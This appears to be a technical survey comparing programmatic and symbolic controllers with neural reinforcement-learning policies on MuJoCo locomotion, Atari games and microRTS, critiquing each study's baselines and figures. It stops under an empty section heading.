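The network and the program would have the same information if the network received the complete map or if the program could see only nearby cells. In the second case, the program could use depth-first search instead, which follows one passage as far as it goes and then returns to the most recent turning it hasn't tried. A robot can physically walk this route, using a stack to record the way back.

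## MuJoCo locomotion: symbolic controllers and the choice of baseline

In MuJoCo, the agent moves a simulated body by setting the torque (turning force) at each joint, so its actions are continuous numbers instead of Karel's five commands. Programs trained directly on reward have come within 3% of a strong network on two bodies and beaten it on a third. The newest controllers, which combine features written by a language model, score far below strong networks on most walking bodies. The paper that introduced them does not compare them with any network trained by trial and error on these tasks, so the gap appears only when their scores are compared with those in other papers.

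### Bodies, torques and rewards

| Body | Description | Torques | Bonus per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Flat runner with a front and a back leg | 6 | none |
| Swimmer | Three links in a fluid | 2 | none |
| Hopper | One leg | 3 | 1 |
| Walker2d | Two legs, moving in a plane | 6 | 1 |
| Ant | Four legs | 8 | 1 |
| Humanoid | Two legs, two arms and a torso | 17 | 5 |

The standard reward for these bodies has up to three parts:

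reward = forward speed + bonus for staying upright − cost of effort

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. For the four bodies with a bonus, it ends early if the robot falls. A Hopper moving at 2 metres per second earns about 3 per step, while one standing still earns 1.

Some experiments add tasks without locomotion. In Reacher, a two-link arm moves its tip to a target. In HumanoidStandup, a fallen humanoid is rewarded for rising. Two pendulum tasks involve balancing one or two poles on a cart.

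### Linear policies and short formulas

The simplest controller for such a body multiplies the observations by a matrix. HalfCheetah has 17 readings and 6 motors, so its matrix has 102 numbers. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies of this kind with augmented random search:

1. Change the matrix slightly in a random direction and run an episode, then run another with the opposite change.
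2. Repeat this for several random directions.
3. Move the matrix towards the changes that gave a higher return than their opposites, and start again.

If a change gives a return of 1,200 and its opposite gives 900, the matrix moves towards the first.

On MuJoCo's locomotion tasks, the linear policies reached returns comparable to those of the best neural methods of the time with no more experience. The search for them used at most a fifteenth of the computation of its fastest competitor. But results varied widely over hundreds of seeds, and *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that some seeds never reach high rewards. A linear policy is a network without hidden layers, so these tasks may require only a much simpler policy than the networks usually trained on them.

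*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) introduced deep symbolic policy, a method that searches for short formulas to use as policies. A recurrent network generates candidate formulas and is trained to favour those with the highest returns. For a body with several joints, the method also needs a trained neural policy, called an anchor. The method finds a formula for one joint while the anchor controls the others, then moves on to the next joint.

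ESPL, the method Guo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (2023), does not use the anchor. It trains a network whose units are operations such as sine, multiplication and division, and prunes the connections until a short formula remains for each joint. Guo, Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of formula with seven neural algorithms, including TD3 (an improved version of DDPG) and SAC (soft actor-critic, which also reuses stored steps and rewards varied actions).

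| Hopper task | Return |
|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,744 |
| SAC | 2,613 |
| PPO | 2,587 |
| ESPL formulas | 2,442 |
| Deep symbolic policy formulas | 2,122 |
| DDPG | 1,679 |

The 2021 formulas score about 620 below TD3 but about 440 above DDPG. This Hopper seems to come from a different simulator, probably PyBullet, because ESPL's formulas use at least 14 observation variables and MuJoCo's Hopper has 11. These scores are therefore not comparable with the Hopper scores below.

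### Programs with soft branches

The most direct early comparison on standard MuJoCo bodies is in an appendix to Qiu and Zhu's paper. Their programs use if-then-else conditions to choose among linear controllers and learn from reward without a neural teacher. The baselines are neural networks trained with SAC on the four walking and running bodies and with TRPO on Swimmer and Reacher. Programs and networks each had 3 million environment steps, and the scores are means of three runs.

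| | Neural policy | Program imitating it | Tree imitating it | Program trained on reward | Gap for the last program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,627 | 3,569 | 2,810 | 10,773 | +3,854 (26%) |
| Ant | 5,786 | 4,875 | 3,504 | 5,680 | +106 (2%) |
| Hopper | 3,634 | 1,646 | 2,995 | 3,535 | +99 (3%) |
| Walker2d | 4,752 | 3,672 | 1,714 | 5,178 | −426 (−9%) |
| Swimmer | 335 | 335 | 334 | 340 | −5 (−1%) |
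| Reacher | −5.01 | −5.79 | −4.79 | −5.05 | +0.04 |

The small gaps are informative because the networks are strong. The small leads are less informative because three runs without a published spread can't establish a 9% difference. In the HalfCheetah row, the imitating program scores 11,058 less than the network. The same language contains a program that scores 10,773, so at least 7,204 of that shortfall comes from the search rather than the limits of the language.

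These programs blend the branches of their if-then-else statements instead of choosing one. Suppose a condition's weighted sum is 0.2, and the controllers on its two branches give torques of 1 and −1. An ordinary program would apply a torque of 1 because the sum is above zero. Qiu and Zhu's program weights the first controller at 55% and the second at 45%, so the torque is 0.1. Every controller contributes to every action, as the units of a network do. The imitating programs also blended their branches, while the trees followed only one.

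On four harder tasks, the programs also contained neural networks. In HalfCheetah Hurdle, the runner must jump over three hurdles. In Pusher, an arm pushes an object to a target. The other two tasks send the Ant to a random goal or through a maze. Qiu and Zhu first trained networks for basic skills, such as moving up or jumping, which the programs then blended. For example, one branch of a maze program is 95% "up" and 5% "left".

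The table gives the final distance from the goal as a share of the starting distance, so lower is better.

| | Program with neural skills | Program with linear controllers only | Neural policy with the same skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant CrossMaze | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Ant RandomGoal | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Pusher | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

PPO and TRPO, which had no pretrained skills, failed to reach the goals. A network that blended the program's pretrained skills did about as well as the program on both Ant tasks, so most of the program's advantage over PPO on those tasks probably came from the skills. The skills are a weaker explanation for the program's lead on the hurdles.

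### The cost of making a program discrete

To turn the blend from Qiu and Zhu's search into one discrete program, the method keeps only the most heavily weighted program depth and makes every condition a hard threshold. Hu and colleagues found that this conversion lowered the return on Ant CrossMaze from 363 to −506, and that further training raised it only to −224.

Their method, DiPRL, avoids an abrupt conversion by penalising the entropy H of the blend's weights during training. In their language, a program's depth fixes its structure, so there is one weight p for each depth from 1 to 6:

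H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₆ log p₆)

H is 0 when one depth has all the weight, and about 1.79 when all six weights are equal. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three depths, H is 1.03 and conversion discards half of the weight. In general, the discarded share is at most 1 − e^(−H). DiPRL's target for H is about 0.18, which limits the share to 16%, and the final values of H were much lower.

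The penalty automatically strengthens when H is above the target and weakens when H is below it. Its strength starts close to zero so that training can explore several depths first. Setting the target to exactly zero lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.61 on DoorKey, a grid task with a key and a locked door.

Hu and colleagues prove that the loss of return is at most Δ/(1 − γ) times the discarded share, where Δ bounds the difference in value between the discarded and retained parts. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 100Δ, so the guarantee is weak unless the discarded share is tiny. The guarantee also covers only the choice of depth. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, Qiu and Zhu's blend already had almost zero entropy, yet its return fell from 250 to −849 when it was converted. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the hard thresholds. DiPRL avoided the drop there, but its reported depths imply that two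 of its three programs had the minimum depth of 1, so they apparently had no conditions to harden.

The next table gives mean returns over three seeds. For Ant RandomGoal it gives the final distance from the goal, where lower is better.

| | HalfCheetah Hurdle | Pusher2D | Ant CrossMaze | Ant RandomGoal (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −780 | −87.1 | −657 | 3.80 |
| Soft blend | 250 | −82.4 | 363 | 1.84 |
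| Blend made discrete | −849 | −102.7 | −506 | 3.05 |
| The same after more training | −444 | −80.4 | −224 | 2.35 |
| DiPRL | 724 | −78.6 | 220 | 0.99 |

DiPRL's return gap against PPO is −1,504 on the hurdles, −8 on Pusher2D and −877 in the maze. These tasks were already known to be difficult for PPO. PPO was also run with the same settings as the programs, which may not suit a network. On the five simpler tasks in the same paper, where PPO learns well, PPO ties with DiPRL on CartPole and scores higher on the other four, for example 283 to 260 on LunarLander.

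It is also unclear whether the programs and PPO started with the same skills. Hu and colleagues ran the earlier method using its original implementation, but their description of the language doesn't mention pretrained skill networks. If the experiments kept those networks, the programs could already move the body when training began, while PPO had to learn to do so. Either way, the experiment provides much better evidence about converting soft programs than about how programs compare with networks.

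### Features from a language model

Ahmed and colleagues return to the linear controller and its random search, but change what the matrix multiplies. Claude Opus 4.8 reads 40 recorded steps of random movement and writes a function that computes 14 features. Part of the one for HalfCheetah looks like this, with plainer names:

```
def features(s, t):
    return [
        1.0,
        tanh(s.height / 0.2),
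        tanh(s.forward_speed),
        tanh(s.back_thigh + s.back_shin + s.back_foot),
        tanh(s.pitch * s.forward_speed / 0.5),
        sin(0.3 * t),      # a clock that repeats every 21 steps
        ...
    ]
```

The controller rescales the features to a common range, multiplies them by a matrix of 84 numbers (14 for each of the 6 motors) and clips the results to the allowed torques. Random search fits the matrix to maximize the return over whole episodes. The model writes several sets of features independently, without seeing how earlier sets scored, and the system keeps the best of the fitted controllers.

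The published comparison covers ten tasks. GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder use a language model to write a simulator of each task, then plan within it. CQL (conservative Q-learning) is a deep reinforcement learning method that learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded steps. The last column shows the results of a planner that uses the true simulator.

| | Code to Control | GIF-MCTS | WorldCoder | CQL | Planner with true simulator |
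|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −87 | −69 | −1 | 893 |
| Swimmer | 321 | −11 | −19 | 28 | 318 |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 57 | 8 | 137 | 229 |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 32 | 9 | 278 | 335 |
| Ant | 1,004 | 448 | 397 | 998 | 1,305 |
| Humanoid | 473 | 154 | 299 | 393 | 1,861 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 5 | 15 | 67 | 43 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,359 | 84 | 100 | 164 | 242 |
| Reacher | −9.2 | −7.0 | −8.9 | −11.5 | −6.8 |
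| HumanoidStandup | 127,370 | 29,715 | 29,671 | 51,046 | 138,076 |

The written controllers beat CQL on every task and beat the planner with the true simulator on six, but these are weak baselines. The planner scores 43 out of a possible 1,000 on Inverted Pendulum, a beginner's task, so its scores reflect the limits of its planning more than the difficulty of the tasks. The table has no online baseline, meaning a network that learns by practising the task. Ahmed and colleagues trained PPO for their Atari experiments, but not for these.

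### Gaps against networks that practise

Four other papers report online returns. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *RN-D* (2026) use version 4 of the standard environments, while *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) and *Policy as Data* (2026) use version 5. Ahmed and colleagues don't state their version, and training budgets differ too, so the gaps below are approximate. Where the papers disagree, the table gives the lowest and highest scores.

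| | Code to Control | PPO | SAC or TD3 | Gap to PPO | Gap to SAC or TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 1,864 | 10,119 to 10,574 | −2,095 | +6,160 to +6,615 |
| Swimmer | 321 | 362 | 103 | +42 | −218 |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 1,621 to 2,498 | 2,364 to 3,226 | +466 to +1,342 | +1,209 to +2,071 |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 3,626 | 3,946 | +2,237 | +2,557 |
| Ant | 1,004 | 376 to 4,230 | 3,157 to 6,162 | −628 to +3,226 | +2,153 to +5,158 |
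| Humanoid | 473 | 197 to 2,370 | 4,964 to 6,806 | −276 to +1,897 | +4,491 to +6,333 |

SAC and TD3 beat the written controllers by a wide margin on every body except Swimmer. PPO's scores are much less consistent, differing by a factor of about 11 on Ant and 12 on Humanoid, so whether PPO beats the written controllers depends on which run is used. On HalfCheetah, PPO's 1,864 is also far below what a network can achieve, since the method proposed in *Policy as Data* scores 7,099 in the same comparison.

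The usual ranking of the neural algorithms is reversed on Swimmer, probably because of how they discount future rewards. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) trained PPO without discounting on this task because the discounting normally used with SAC did not work there. Random search avoids the problem by using the total return of each episode. SAC's low score therefore comes from its training objective, and the written controller's lead of 218 is not evidence that a formula suits swimming better than a network.

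On the two pendulum tasks, the written controllers score at or very near the maximum, so a network could hardly do better. On Reacher, Qiu and Zhu's TRPO network scored −5.0, compared with −9.2 for the written controller.

### Written features against raw readings

Since the search method already works with raw observations, the natural test of the language model's features is to compare them with a linear policy fitted to those observations by the same search. Ahmed and colleagues don't report this baseline, so their results can't show whether the features raised the return.

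The HalfCheetah features give some reason for doubt. They reduce 12 joint angles and speeds to five combined numbers, such as the sum of the three back-leg angles. A linear policy on the raw readings can set each motor according to the position of its own joint, but this controller does not receive those positions separately. It gains two clocks, a product of pitch and speed, and limits on extreme values. After fitting, the clocks had relatively small weights, so the controller relies mainly on information that a linear policy would also have.

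Features could be more useful on a robot with many readings, because the search has fewer weights to fit. Humanoid has 45 positions and velocities and 17 motors, so a linear policy on those readings needs 765 weights, compared with 238 for 14 features. But 14 features may discard information that the robot needs for balance, and the Humanoid score doesn't show that having fewer weights made up for any lost information.

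Qiu and Zhu's program, which combines linear controllers with soft branches, scored 10,773 on HalfCheetah, well above the written controller's 3,959. The comparison is inexact because the environment versions and training differ, but programs can evidently score much higher than the written controller.

### Returns without the upright bonus

Ahmed and colleagues also report how far their controllers travelled, which changes how several scores should be interpreted. The table separates the per-step bonus from the rest of the return, assuming the standard value of 1 for Hopper and Walker2d.

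| | Return | Upright bonus | Everything else | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | none | 3,959 | 212.55 m |
| Swimmer | 321 | none | 321 | 12.83 m |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 1,000 | 155 | 1.46 m |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 1,000 | 389 | 3.12 m |
| Humanoid | 473 | 512 | −39 | −0.44 m |

HalfCheetah runs at an average of 4.25 metres per second, while Hopper and Walker2d mostly stand. Humanoid stands only briefly and finishes slightly behind its starting point. At the standard bonus of 5 per step, its return of 512 corresponds to about 102 steps, or a tenth of a full episode.

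On Hopper, the constant bonus described earlier makes the relative gap in returns much smaller than the gap in forward movement. SAC's return of 3,015 in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* includes at most 1,000 from the bonus, so at least 2,015 came from moving forward. Code to Control earned about 155 from moving forward. Its return is 62% lower than SAC's with the bonus and at least 92% lower without it.

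High neural scores need the same care, because a Humanoid that stands still for a whole episode earns nearly 5,000. SAC's score of 4,988 in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* therefore doesn't by itself show that the robot walks. The score of 6,806 in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* does require forward movement, since the bonus for staying upright accounts for at most 5,000 of it.

On Ant, the written controller's 1,004 and CQL's 998 are both close to the 1,000 that a motionless robot would receive. PPO's 376 in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* is much lower, so that network either fell early or lost more reward to effort penalties than it gained by moving. The written controller could therefore have outscored it without walking.

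## Atari games: distilled trees and controllers written by language models

Neither programs nor networks score consistently higher on Atari games. Small decision trees match the networks they imitate on most of the games in one study, while Python controllers written by a language model beat PPO on some games and lose to it on others. Nearly all of these programs have an advantage over a standard Atari network, because other software finds the objects on the screen for them. The language model also has prior knowledge of famous games, and the Atari experiments don't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of what the model learns from play.

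### Pixels and object lists

An Atari screen has 210 rows of 160 pixels. A standard neural agent receives the last few screens as grids of brightness values and has to learn which patches are the ball, the paddle and the wall. Convolutional layers suit this task because they can detect the same pattern anywhere on the screen.

A short, readable program can't do much with 33,600 pixels. Whether one particular pixel is bright reveals almost nothing about the game, and a rule for recognising a ball from its pixels would be long. Researchers therefore usually give the program a list of objects instead. Most recent studies use OCAtari, a tool that extracts each object's position and size from the running game. A moment in Pong might look like this, with y measured downwards from the top of the screen:

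```
{"player": {"x": 140, "y": 100, "w": 4, "h": 15, "dx": 0, "dy": 0},
 "ball":   {"x": 80,  "y": 104, "w": 2, "h": 4,  "dx": 2, "dy": 3},
 "enemy":  {"x": 16,  "y": 98,  "w": 4, "h": 15, "dx": 0, "dy": 2}}
```

A program can now compare the ball's height with the paddle's in one line, and dx and dy give each object's speed.

But a list can leave out something the player needs. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a policy can't respond to its oxygen level if the list omits the oxygen bar. In Ms. Pac-Man, object detectors may treat the maze walls as background.

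### VIPER's Pong tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, the distillation method that produced the trees in several earlier comparisons. They tested it on Pong, where two paddles return a ball and the first side to 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so 21 is perfect.

The neural oracle, a deep Q-network that played from images, averaged 21.0 over 50 games. VIPER's tree had 769 nodes and also scored 21.0. The tree's inputs were the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of its own paddle.

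VIPER adapts dataset aggregation so that the tree concentrates on situations where a mistake is costly. It weights each situation by the oracle's estimate of future return after the best action minus its estimate after the worst one. Suppose these estimates are 0.90 and 0.88 when the ball is far away, but 0.90 and −0.10 when it is about to pass the paddle. The weights are 0.02 and 1, so VIPER samples the second situation 50 times as often when it fits the tree. The resulting trees are much smaller than those from plain dataset aggregation:

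| Pong score | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with plain dataset aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's tree had to grow from 127 nodes to 769 to gain the last point. The tie is also limited evidence that the two policies play equally well, since the maximum score in Pong is 21.

### Distilled trees on more games

Kohler and colleagues (2024) used their method, INTERPRETER, to distil PPO into trees on eight Atari games, after training PPO for 20 million steps per game. In their algorithm, the teacher labels the same object-based states that the tree takes as input, whereas VIPER's teacher uses images and its tree does not. Each run fits ten trees and keeps the one with the best return.

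With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat PPO on six of the eight games. On Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, trees with as few as 16 nodes could beat it. A tree can outscore the PPO policy it copies because it always takes the same action in the same situation, while PPO normally samples its actions from a probability distribution. Choosing the best of ten trees also helps.

The type of test a tree uses strongly affects its returns. INTERPRETER's trees can test the difference between two features, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs a long series of questions to make the same comparison (is the paddle above 50, is the ball above 50, is the paddle above 60, and so on). In these experiments, no tree limited to single-feature tests came close to PPO's returns.

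Tennis was the clearest failure, with no single tree of up to 64 nodes matching PPO. Kohler and colleagues then fitted one 32-node tree for each side of the net and joined them with a test of which side the player was on. The joined program outscored the single 64-node tree. The test uses the difference between two features, so the joined program is still an ordinary INTERPRETER tree, with about 65 nodes. At least part of the single tree's shortfall therefore came from the search, because the tree-fitting algorithm picks one split at a time and never found this arrangement.

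The published Pong program, which scores 15.5, has a different weakness. One of its six tests uses the opponent's vertical position, which normally follows the ball's almost exactly. In a variant where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, the two positions no longer match, so the program scores lower. Using the ball's position in that test instead prevented the drop without lowering the score in the normal game.

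In a larger experiment, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled roughly 400 policies on object-based Atari games (*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*). Even with the best imitation method, these policies scored lower than their teachers on average. This is less favourable than the 2024 result, but the average covers linear policies, trees and small networks of many sizes, whereas the 2024 result covers the best tree from each run. The teachers were also pre-trained networks from a public collection whose Atari agents normally read pixels, so some may have reacted to things missing from the object lists.

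The same experiment compares trees with small networks more directly, because both imitated the same teachers from the same object lists. Trees tended to come closer to the teacher's score on Atari, while networks did better on classic control tasks. The student networks used standard settings and 500 training iterations, so better tuning might change which form does better.

### Python policies with hints about the game

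In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) replaced the neural teacher with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which revised Python policies for three games over 20 rounds of play. The DQN and PPO scores come from published runs of standard implementations.

| | Program | DQN | PPO | Human | Gap to DQN | Gap to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
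| Pong | 21 | 20 | 19 | 14.6 | −1 | −2 |
| Breakout | 353 | 302 | 443 | 30.5 | −51 | +90 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 1,668.7 | +183 | −261 |

The programs took 36 to 91 minutes to develop, compared with 2 to 27 hours for the networks. This advantage depends on the implementation, though. Kuang and colleagues note that a neural agent running 32 games in parallel can score about 450 on Breakout in 33 minutes.

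People supplied much of the strategy. The starting code for Breakout separated predicting the ball's path from choosing a target, and its comments gave the value of each row of bricks and recommended opening a tunnel to the top. The model also received written advice that depended on its score. On Pong, the best score was 7 when the feedback covered only short stretches of play, and 21 when it included whole games and this advice. Such help resembles a sketch, although the model could depart from it.

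The Breakout environment also served a new ball automatically after each lost life, which removed a step that language models can miss. In *AtariBench* (2026), where models play directly from images, Gemini 2.5 Flash could stall after losing a ball because it failed to press start.

Kuang and colleagues turned off sticky actions, the random repeats that make an Atari game unpredictable. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) gives a reason to be cautious about scores obtained this way. In seven deterministic Atari games, trained policies kept their scores after the experimenters reduced them to versions that ignored the screen. A fixed sequence of moves can evidently score well if the game always unfolds the same way. The published Pong program does respond to the ball, but its constants could still suit one course of play. INTERPRETER's trees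 played the harder version, with sticky actions on.

A follow-up, *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026), gave PPO and DQN the same object information as the programs on eight games. The programs reached their best scores in much less time, but those scores were high in only some of the games. The inputs still weren't quite equal, since the networks received bare numbers while the language model received labels such as "Ball".

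The amount of play before each revision also affected the scores. Nie and colleagues compared revising after every step with revising after a longer stretch of play, using five trials per game. Longer stretches worked better on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while single steps worked better on Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest.

### The revision loop in Code to Control

Ahmed and colleagues use a simpler loop with fewer hints about each game. The model writes a Python function and revises it after each episode, using the record of play and the score. For Atari, the model is Claude Haiku 4.5, a run lasts up to 20 episodes, and the system keeps the program with the highest score. The prompt contains the format of the object list, the current objects, the allowed actions and general advice on writing controllers. It does not state the rules or the goal, or give an example of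 good play.

Each revision starts from the latest program, even if an earlier one was better. Of 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best so far in their run, and 28% scored more than a quarter below the previous episode. The best program typically appeared in the fifth episode. None of the programs crashed, so the lower scores came from working code that played worse. Returning to the best program before each revision, as hill climbing does, might waste fewer episodes, but could also leave the search stuck at a local optimum.

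The most instructive revision came in Pong. An early controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stayed still when it was within 8 pixels. It scored −8, and the record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The model changed two numbers in effect, and the next episode scored +18. With simpler names, the revised program is:

```
def policy(ball, player):
    target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy    # before: ball.y
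    if player.y < target - 4:        # before: target - 8
        return "down"
    if player.y > target + 4:        # before: target + 8
        return "up"
    return "noop"                    # stay still
```

Suppose the paddle is at 100 and the ball is at 104, moving down by 3 pixels per step. The old program computes a difference of 4 and keeps the paddle still. It starts moving the paddle two steps later, when the ball reaches 110. The new program immediately moves the paddle down toward 104 + 5 × 3 = 119, where the ball will be in five steps.

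The program doesn't account for the ball bouncing off a wall, yet its best score is only 3 points below perfect. Both changes came in the same revision, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

### Six games against PPO

Each run's score comes from its best single episode, and the reported result is the median of these scores over three seeds. The result is therefore not the average score the chosen program would earn over many new episodes.

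By this measure, the controllers beat PPO trained for 100,000 steps on all six games. PPO trained for 20 million steps gave a mixed result:

| Higher score | Games |
|---|---|
| Python controller | Space Invaders, Asterix, Fishing Derby |
| PPO after 20 million steps | Pong, Breakout, Freeway |

On Pong, the controller scored +18, far above three other methods that use a language model. ReAct, which queries the model for every action, scored −17. WorldCoder, which plans with a simulator as in the MuJoCo tests, scored −19, and PoE-World, a similar method, scored −17. Ahmed and colleagues show the scores for the other five games only in a chart, so the direction of each gap is clearer than its size.

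Producing the Pong program took 25,312 steps of play, while PPO's longer training run took about 790 times as many. Most games took fewer than 60,000 steps. The program chose an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 microseconds for PPO, 46 milliseconds for WorldCoder's planning and 1.29 seconds for ReAct. An Atari game runs at 60 frames per second, so an agent that acts every fourth frame has about 67 milliseconds to decide. PPO is easily fast enough, so the program's extra speed gives it no advantage in the game.

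Ahmed and colleagues don't specify whether PPO received screen images or object lists as input. If it received images, it had to use part of its training to learn to detect the ball, and the comparison at 100,000 steps is weak evidence about programs as such. Either way, PPO is a poor choice when training steps are limited, because it discards each batch of experience after a few updates.

### Networks built for 100,000 steps

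Networks designed for the Atari 100k benchmark provide a stronger baseline. The benchmark allows an agent 100,000 actions, or a little under two hours of play, and these networks reuse their experience heavily. Many also learn a model of the game and use it for extra practice or planning. The table gives the range of average scores for the agents listed in *NASDAQ* (2026), *DyMoDreamer* (2025), *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026).

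| | Random play | Human | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 | 15 | −15.4 | 20.9 |
| Breakout | 2 | 30 | 10 | 341.6 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30 | 0 | 34 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 854 | 3,698 |

On Pong, the best of these networks scores 2.9 points higher than the Python controller. The network used about four times as many steps, but its score is an average over 100 episodes, while the controller's comes from its best episode. On this game, the claim that written controllers beat deep reinforcement learning at 100,000 steps therefore holds against PPO but not against the strongest networks.

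The choice of network can matter more than the choice between network and program. On Breakout, the highest score among the networks is 34 times the lowest with the same amount of play. Freeway is difficult because the agent earns a point only when its chicken gets all the way across a road, which random play almost never achieves. *DyMoDreamer* made its agent's early actions much less random on this game alone, but the agent still scored only 6.4. Neural methods, too, sometimes get game-specific help.

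Human scores are also an unreliable reference. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists a human average of 25.6 for Freeway instead of 30, so whether a score of 28 is above human level depends on which average is used.

The strongest code-based Pong result comes from *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes a rulebook for the game, turns it into a simulator in code, and corrects both when a prediction is wrong. For example, the rulebook initially had the ball always leaving a paddle at an angle, and the model changed that rule after a horizontal return. The finished controller estimates the state of play from recent frames and uses the simulator to choose each action, without calling the language model. It won three games with different openings, each by 21–0.

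This ties the best networks, which reached 21 after 200 million frames, and slightly beats EfficientZero V2, a network that scored 20.8 after 400,000. Zhao and colleagues report that learning took 9,504 frames, but that figure almost certainly omits the games they used to test the controller during learning. At four frames per action, 9,504 frames is 2,376 actions, while the shortest of the three wins took 3,358. Learning stopped only after a 21–0 win, so that game alone would probably have exceeded the reported total.

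### What the language model already knew

Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders are among the most widely described video games, and many public programs play them, so a language model given objects named "player", "ball" and "enemy" needs little explanation of the rules.

A language model that knows the game can still play it badly when it chooses one action at a time. ReAct scored −17, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the same model that built the winning controller scored −19 when it chose each action directly. The model's knowledge is much more useful when it can write a rule once, test it over thousands of steps and correct it.

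Ahmed and colleagues also included part of the Pong solution in the prompt's general advice. They told the model to act on where objects are going instead of where they are, and suggested using velocities and simple thresholds. The successful revision did this, so people had supplied the main idea before the first episode. The record of play helped the model determine where to apply it.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, found a more direct case of prior knowledge. One of their model's policies reproduced a maze layout from public documentation, so they had to replace the maze. They also tested the model on newly generated grid worlds, whose solutions it couldn't have memorised. Its programs matched the best reinforcement learning algorithms, although neither approach solved two of the five worlds. A language model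 can therefore write good policies for unfamiliar tasks, at least when the observation includes a map.

A similar test for Atari could hide the object names or change the rules. If the controllers still improved as quickly, familiarity with the games would be a less likely explanation for their low step counts. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill defend the unequal comparison on the grounds that someone who needs a working controller may not care where the knowledge came from. But the comparison can't show that code is easier to learn than network weights, because only the language model starts with knowledge of the task.

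### Flappy Bird under changed physics

Ahmed and colleagues changed the rules in Flappy Bird, where the player makes a falling bird flap to pass through gaps between pipes. The game has no natural end, so they stopped each test after 20,000 steps. The controller written by the language model survived to the end after 21,419 steps of practice. PPO needed 2 million steps, about 93 times as many, to play comparably well.

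They then tested the controllers from three runs under eight changes to gravity, drag, flap strength, pipe speed and gap width. Without adjustment, all three survived to the end under four of the changes: stronger gravity, added drag, a rise in gravity partway through and a narrower gap.

A narrower gap probably causes little trouble because the published program calculates the gap's edges from the pipes at every step. Near a pipe, it flaps when the bird comes within a safety margin of the lower edge. The margin is a quarter of the gap's height, with a minimum of 20 pixels, so it shrinks from 30 pixels for a 120-pixel gap to 22.5 for a 90-pixel gap. Other constants are fixed, such as the 80-pixel distance at which this rule takes over, which faster pipes cover in less time.

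When a controller failed, Ahmed and colleagues kept its code and searched for new constants by running it in the changed game, without calling the language model again. This restored full survival in three of five failed cases and lengthened survival in the other two. They did not test PPO under the same changes or retrain it on them, so the two methods' returns cannot be compared under the new physics. New constants could not fix the controller when gravity was reversed, because that change required a program with a different structure.

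## microRTS: synthesised strategies against trained networks in direct matches

In the strategy game microRTS, programs found by search have won most of their published matches against networks, including matches against a network that had won the game's annual competition. That network beat the programs on the smallest of six maps in one experiment, and beat one of three sets of programs in another. In an experiment from October 2026, newer networks beat several human-written champions, but the experiment didn't include any synthesised programs.

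### The game

Two players share a grid, and each usually starts with a base and at least one worker. Workers collect resources, construct buildings and can also fight. A base trains more workers, and a barracks trains three kinds of combat unit. Light units are fast and require few resources, ranged units attack from a distance but die easily, and heavy units are slow, require many resources and are hard for light units to damage. A player wins by destroying everything the opponent owns.

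Both players act at the same time, and actions take several game cycles. A light unit, for example, takes 80 cycles to train and 8 to move one cell, according to Moraes and colleagues' work on InnateCoder. The MicroRTS AI Competition's *General Rules* (2025) give each agent 100 milliseconds per cycle and declare a tie after 5,000 cycles on a 16 × 16 map. Every idle unit can receive its own order, so ten units with six options each have about 60 million combinations of orders. The maps in the experiments below range from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64 cells, and a strategy that suits one may fail on another.

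### Winning rates and cycles of wins

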